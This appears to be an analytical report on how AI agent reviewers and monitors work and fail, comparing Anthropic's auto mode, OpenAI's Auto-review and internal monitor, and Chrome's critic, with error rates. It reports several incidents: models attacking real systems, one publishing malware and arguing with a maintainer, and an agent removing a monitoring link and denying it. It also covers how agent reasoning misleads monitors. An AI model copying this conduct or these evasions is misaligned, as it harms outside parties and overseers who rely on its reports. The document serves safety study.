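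By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. These rates are only a rough guide to effectiveness, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

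Trębacz and colleagues didn't vary what authors wrote in defence of their changes, so the results show the value of access to evidence but don't test whether the reviewer resists a false justification. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer might share the writer's blind spots, or the model might learn to get around its own checks. OpenAI watches for this but has no clean way to measure it. In a separate test on known problems, cutting the reviewer's thinking budget hurt its performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

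OpenAI also tuned the reviewer for a different purpose. It accepts that the reviewer will miss some problems so that developers don't start ignoring it. A finding is worth showing if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should show only findings that are at least 37.5% likely to be right. If a correct finding would instead prevent the loss of a database that takes 6,000 minutes to rebuild, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. An operator who reuses a code reviewer as a safety monitor therefore has to lower its threshold, or it will not report many risks that are worth checking.

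### Claims about intent

Tools can show what code does, but often not whether anyone wanted it to. Trębacz and colleagues found that a deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and avoid claiming too much about what the developer meant. Many of its false alarms come from misreading the user's intentions. Checking code is easier during training, because OpenAI can provide extra information about the task.

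A monitor can get some of the same benefit if the platform gives it the user's original request, unedited by the agent. If the agent claims that "the user wants old databases gone" and the request mentions only disk space, the monitor can see that the claim goes beyond the request. When the request is ambiguous, logs can't show what the user meant, so the monitor has to ask the user or refuse the action.

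Claims about the agent's own intentions are even harder to check. A statement in the reasoning trace such as "I only want to free up space" is still the agent's own account, and the agent may believe it and be wrong. The monitor can avoid relying on such claims by judging whether the action would be acceptable even if the agent's motive were bad. Deleting `orders_eu` might pass that test if the database has a recent backup and no live connections, and the monitor has confirmed the approval with the database's owner.

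## Reviewers in use and incidents on record

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, judges an agent's action without reading the agent's reasons for it. By default, this coding agent asks the user before running a command or changing a file, but many users don't want to be asked. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these users would realistically have no reviewer if they didn't use an imperfect one.

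### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three groups. It immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later through version control. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents, and changes to files outside the project. The command `dropdb orders_eu` would therefore go to the reviewer, but an edit that weakened a security check in the project's own code would not.

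The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage uses reasoning to review only what the first has blocked. The instructions treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to someone else. The deletion of `orders_eu` has the same flaw.

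After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the session ends. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, so Anthropic can use a stricter reviewer than it could if every block ended the session.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision with claims such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also withholds tool results because they can contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look hostile. Justifications inside scripts and file names presumably still reach the reviewer.

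### Error rates and the problem of consent

Anthropic published these figures in March:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which uses reasoning, released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had blocked, but only about 11% of the overeager ones. Reasoning made the reviewer better at telling the two apart, but it also let through some overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

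The 17% is nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. All 52 come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The count leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones that look most reasonable.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The reviewer had read no argument from the agent when it made these mistakes, so stripping out an agent's excuses does not stop a reviewer from constructing its own from what the user said.

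*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, targeted this weak point with tasks whose authorisation was deliberately ambiguous. Error rates from a stress test like this describe hard cases, while Anthropic's 0.4% describes everyday work, so neither result can be assumed to hold for the other kind of work.

Most of the later figures concern other kinds of action. In the study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. The developer Willison (2026) discusses a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against newer Claude models running auto mode, and asks for more independent confirmation. That caution was justified, because Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later succeeded with an attack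 that wasn't in the test set. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a scenario reveals little about how the system would handle a new one. The test also measured the agent and its safeguards together, so if the model ignored every injection, no attempt would have succeeded even with a useless reviewer.

### What the comparison of inputs can show

Anthropic chose the reviewer's inputs partly by experiment. It describes the results in words, without figures.

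| What the reviewer received | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages, tool calls, agent's prose and tool results | Worse on the overeager actions than the version Anthropic chose |
| User's messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but blocked things users had plainly asked for |

The comparison in the first row added prose and tool results together, so it doesn't prove that agents' justifications mislead reviewers in practice. The tool results alone could have caused the whole effect. They are often long, and they may contain text that looks like permission, such as a project guide telling contributors to delete old branches.

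Length is another possible explanation. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Both could be true, and the experiment can't separate them. To isolate persuasion, Anthropic would have to separately test adding the prose, the tool results, and neutral filler as long as the prose. Brown and colleagues used such a filler control with their false expert notes.

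The comparison also doesn't show whether the fuller view made the reviewer worse at telling acceptable actions from harmful ones or just more lenient. Blackwell's test, at equal false-alarm rates, would settle this. Similarly, the tool-calls-only version could miss less simply because it blocks more of everything. If a user writes "delete orders_eu", that message is the best available evidence that the deletion is acceptable, and a reviewer that never sees it lacks evidence an ideal reviewer would use.

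Anthropic's result is a fair reason for the company to have shipped the version it did. But it is weak evidence about persuasion, and it doesn't give designers of other monitors enough reason to conclude that tool results do more harm than good.

### Auto-review keeps the agent's messages

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that OpenAI released in April for Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run local commands and edit certain files without asking. The reviewer considers only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

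According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself without changing anything, but rarely does.

In the running example, this reviewer would read "I'm removing a staging copy the owner has approved" and might see the two hundred live connections, both of which auto mode would strip. But it wouldn't see the agent's reasoning, "can't find any approval, but the name looks like staging". OpenAI's own preliminary research found that monitors learn more from an agent's reasoning than from its replies, so Auto-review discards what is probably the more candid text and keeps what the agent wrote for a reader. The tool outputs may compensate by giving the reviewer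 something to check the messages against. Trębacz and colleagues don't report results for a version without the messages, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the messages help.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the sandbox requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three main categories. Including other categories, such as destructive deletions, raises the miss rate for prompt injections to 9.8%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a harder set of whole sessions, the reviewer missed 3.9%. This test counts a session as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, so a reviewer could get credit for refusing a harmless step while approving the harmful one.

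Auto-review's 9.7% against auto mode's 17% doesn't show that Auto-review is better. OpenAI tested on synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic used real ones. The false-alarm rates are also calculated over different sets of actions, because Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. A user's approval is also a poor standard of harmlessness when users approve nearly everything.

OpenAI reports that its testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands that no user had approved. It also warns against treating Auto-review as protection from a scheming model, which could write a request that looks harmless or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

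Codex addresses the consent problem found in auto mode by letting a user approve the exact action that was refused, for one retry. It then inserts a marker that the reviewer can see, although the reviewer may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. The reviewer no longer has to guess whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push, and the approval comes from the user rather than from the agent's account of what the user wants. In Grossman's terms, this makes the claim that the user consented more like one that can be verified.

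### Chrome's critic sees almost nothing

Google went further than either company in limiting the information its reviewer receives. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that checks the browser agent's proposed actions. A planning model reads web pages and chooses an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The critic, a separate model, receives only metadata about the action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and the planning model has to plan again.

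Google designed the critic to resist prompt injection by keeping raw web content away from it. Any protection from the agent's own arguments is a side effect, and its extent depends on whether the planner writes any of the metadata. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that it has a simpler job.

The critic's check is simple for a T-shirt but would be much harder for `orders_eu`, because deleting a large database does serve the goal of freeing up disk space. A critic that checks only whether an action fits the goal might approve the deletion. Chrome partly covers this gap by having the agent ask the user's permission before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential steps. Google offers rewards to people who find security flaws, but Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

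### Looking for intent afterwards

OpenAI also uses a monitor to check its employees' coding agents. The monitor reads everything, including the agents' reasoning. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and people then investigate them.

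| System | What it reads | When it acts | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | User's messages, tool calls | Before the action | Overeagerness and honest mistakes |
| Auto-review | User's messages, agent's messages, tool calls and outputs | Before the agent leaves the sandbox | Serious or irreversible harm |
| Chrome's critic | Metadata about the action | Before the action | Prompt injection |
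| OpenAI's internal monitor | Everything, including reasoning | After the session | Conduct that departs from the user's intent or company rules |

The systems read different things largely because they have different purposes. A reviewer that can block `dropdb orders_eu` has to decide whether the user allowed it. The agent's motive hardly matters, since the customers' data will be gone whether the agent lied or made a mistake. A monitor that reads the session half an hour later can't save the database, but it can help establish why the agent deleted it and whether other agents are likely to do the same. The agent's reasoning is often the best evidence for this. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. A blocking reviewer can stop a harmful action even when the agent has concealed its motive, and a monitor that reads reasoning can detect a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

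In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or at most about one in 10,000, led to moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting them made such behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it.

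The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported. This would be good evidence of a very low miss rate if employees and the monitor missed things independently. But an agent with a plausible explanation could convince both, and those sessions would be neither reported nor flagged. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic.

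A monitor also misses any traffic that isn't sent to it. In March, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring. Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the system for three weeks over the summer and found new vulnerabilities, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Rein works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates that monitoring at the time covered 99.2% of internal Codex traffic, but only about 75% to 94% of other agentic traffic that stronger models handled through an internal interface, though that range is very uncertain. OpenAI's March figure seems to describe its standard coding setups, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimates, but agents working outside those setups were much less likely to be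 monitored.

In October, an OpenAI agent removed a link to the monitoring system while adapting some code, then denied it when asked. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) also describes an agent that interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering automated security alerts, and cleared their recipient list. No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI hasn't established whether the agents were evading oversight or following their instructions too rigidly.

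A record of code changes is enough to disprove the denial. It can't show whether the agent in the other case sincerely misread the instruction about Slack, but a reviewer that can block actions doesn't need to know that, because nobody had authorised the agent to switch off security alerts. OpenAI now requires Auto-review for internal Codex use and says that it detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring.

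### The September 2026 assessment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents, including the PyPI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. All four happened in hacking exercises that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model lost access to its target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outside systems, after it tried and failed to abandon an impossible task.

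Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have caught the first three. The offline monitor in the table is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, and it is mainly meant to detect catastrophic sabotage.

| Incident | Offline monitor with reasoning | Offline monitor without reasoning | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | 66% |
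| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing | 7% |

The Mythos 5 result is better evidence of persuasion than the March comparison of inputs, because Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the tool results. Removing the reasoning also shortened the record, so length could still explain a little of the change. But according to Anthropic, the monitor missed cases because the reasoning had convinced it that the activity was permitted.

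The user's instructions, which the monitor could read in both versions, also described a simulation with no internet access. Even so, the monitor flagged half the actions once the reasoning was removed. The reasoning probably did more than repeat the instructions, because it also explained away evidence against that description. For instance, when security scanners installed the malicious package, Mythos 5's reasoning described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

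Some of those explanations would have been easy to check. Anthropic's first account of the incident, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged, when the year really was 2026. A monitor with access to a clock could have rejected that argument without judging whether the agent was sincere.

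The opposite happened with the internal research model, where the offline monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the rest of the record didn't make the harm clear. An operator who had removed reasoning to fix the Mythos 5 failure would have missed this incident. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and keeping the alarms from both runs, would have caught all three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't report how often either version flags harmless sessions, so how many false alarms this would raise is unknown.

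Auto mode's results suggest that an exception written by the operator can also lead a reviewer to allow an attack. Auto mode's reviewer never sees the agent's reasoning, yet it would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the reviewer is instructed not to block.

For Mythos 5, the rule about three consecutive blocks matters more than the 66% block rate alone. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which was also blocked. If blocks fell at random, three in a row would come after about seven actions on average at a rate of 66%. At 7%, they would take about 3,000 actions, and the limit of 20 total blocks would take effect sooner. After three consecutive blocks the system asks the user, but the testers in Anthropic's approval study accepted most of the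 dangerous commands put to them. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the attack could have continued without the user's knowledge, but that doesn't mean the user would have stopped it.

Other safeguards would have caught these incidents more easily, though partly because they react to hacking as a whole subject. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off in such evaluations because they would flag too much.

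### Questioning the agent about its reasons

Anthropic's investigators also asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authority to access the real company's system, and it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authority and whether it covered a real production system, the model answered every time that it didn't cover one. A monitor could easily ask who granted the authority before allowing an action, then check any name or ticket the agent gave.

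This worked much less well with Mythos 5. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% compared with 13%). Its answers depended on who it was told would read them, which is a good reason for a monitor not to treat them as independent evidence.

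The fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without its context gave better answers. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas only 1% of the model's actions during the incident were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating the question. A monitor could use this method by judging each output before reading the agent's interpretation. However, Anthropic used it to study the models, and a working monitor would also have to recognise real simulations.

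Momentum may explain part of the difference. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the investigators inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before a harmful action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A monitor that reads a long session from the beginning might drift in the same way, though Anthropic didn't test this.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic now runs monitors that can halt a training or evaluation run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic replayed the incidents. They have an advantage over the offline monitor because a connection to the internet is a fact whether or not the agent judges that internet to be real. Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal agentic use and added a classifier for incidents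 of this kind. In September it was still working to make the offline monitor harder to mislead.

The other changes concern the agents. Anthropic built a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some environments that teach models to respect boundaries, which it now calls a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of these environments averaged about 2.8. Less biased agents give monitors fewer bad arguments, but they don't make the monitors better at resisting the ones that remain. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, always after stating that the situation was fake. It was fake, so the rate may overstate how often they would do this on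 the real internet.

A separate incident came closer to open persuasion. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a maintainer of a real software project warned the model, it replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". The reviewer was a person, and a single exchange can't show how often such replies work. But it does show that a current model will argue with someone who objects to its code, even when researchers haven't scripted the argument.

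### Misses that nobody has counted

A company can count false alarms fairly easily, because somebody usually complains or retries, but it can count a miss only if something else reveals it, which can take months. Anthropic's first review for incidents covered about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three. A fourth, from January, was found in August, when staff preparing material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the review had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage of the scan looked for public internet addresses and similar traces, which don't depend on the agent's account of its actions. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. If Claude read the agents' reasoning, it may have had the same weakness as the offline monitor.

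Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell or rely on the systems. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Its existing review of another Anthropic document was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

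The number of cases is also very small. The only published field result in which removing an agent's reasoning fixed a failing monitor comes from a single session. Its nearly two thousand actions aren't independent tests, because most reflect the same mistaken belief. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points would take roughly 220 independent harmful actions, four times as many as Anthropic had in March. Detecting a modest difference between two monitor views would take more. Companies could collect such cases faster by pooling them, provided they stored the agent's reasoning, its messages and the tool results in separate fields so that researchers could remove each in turn.
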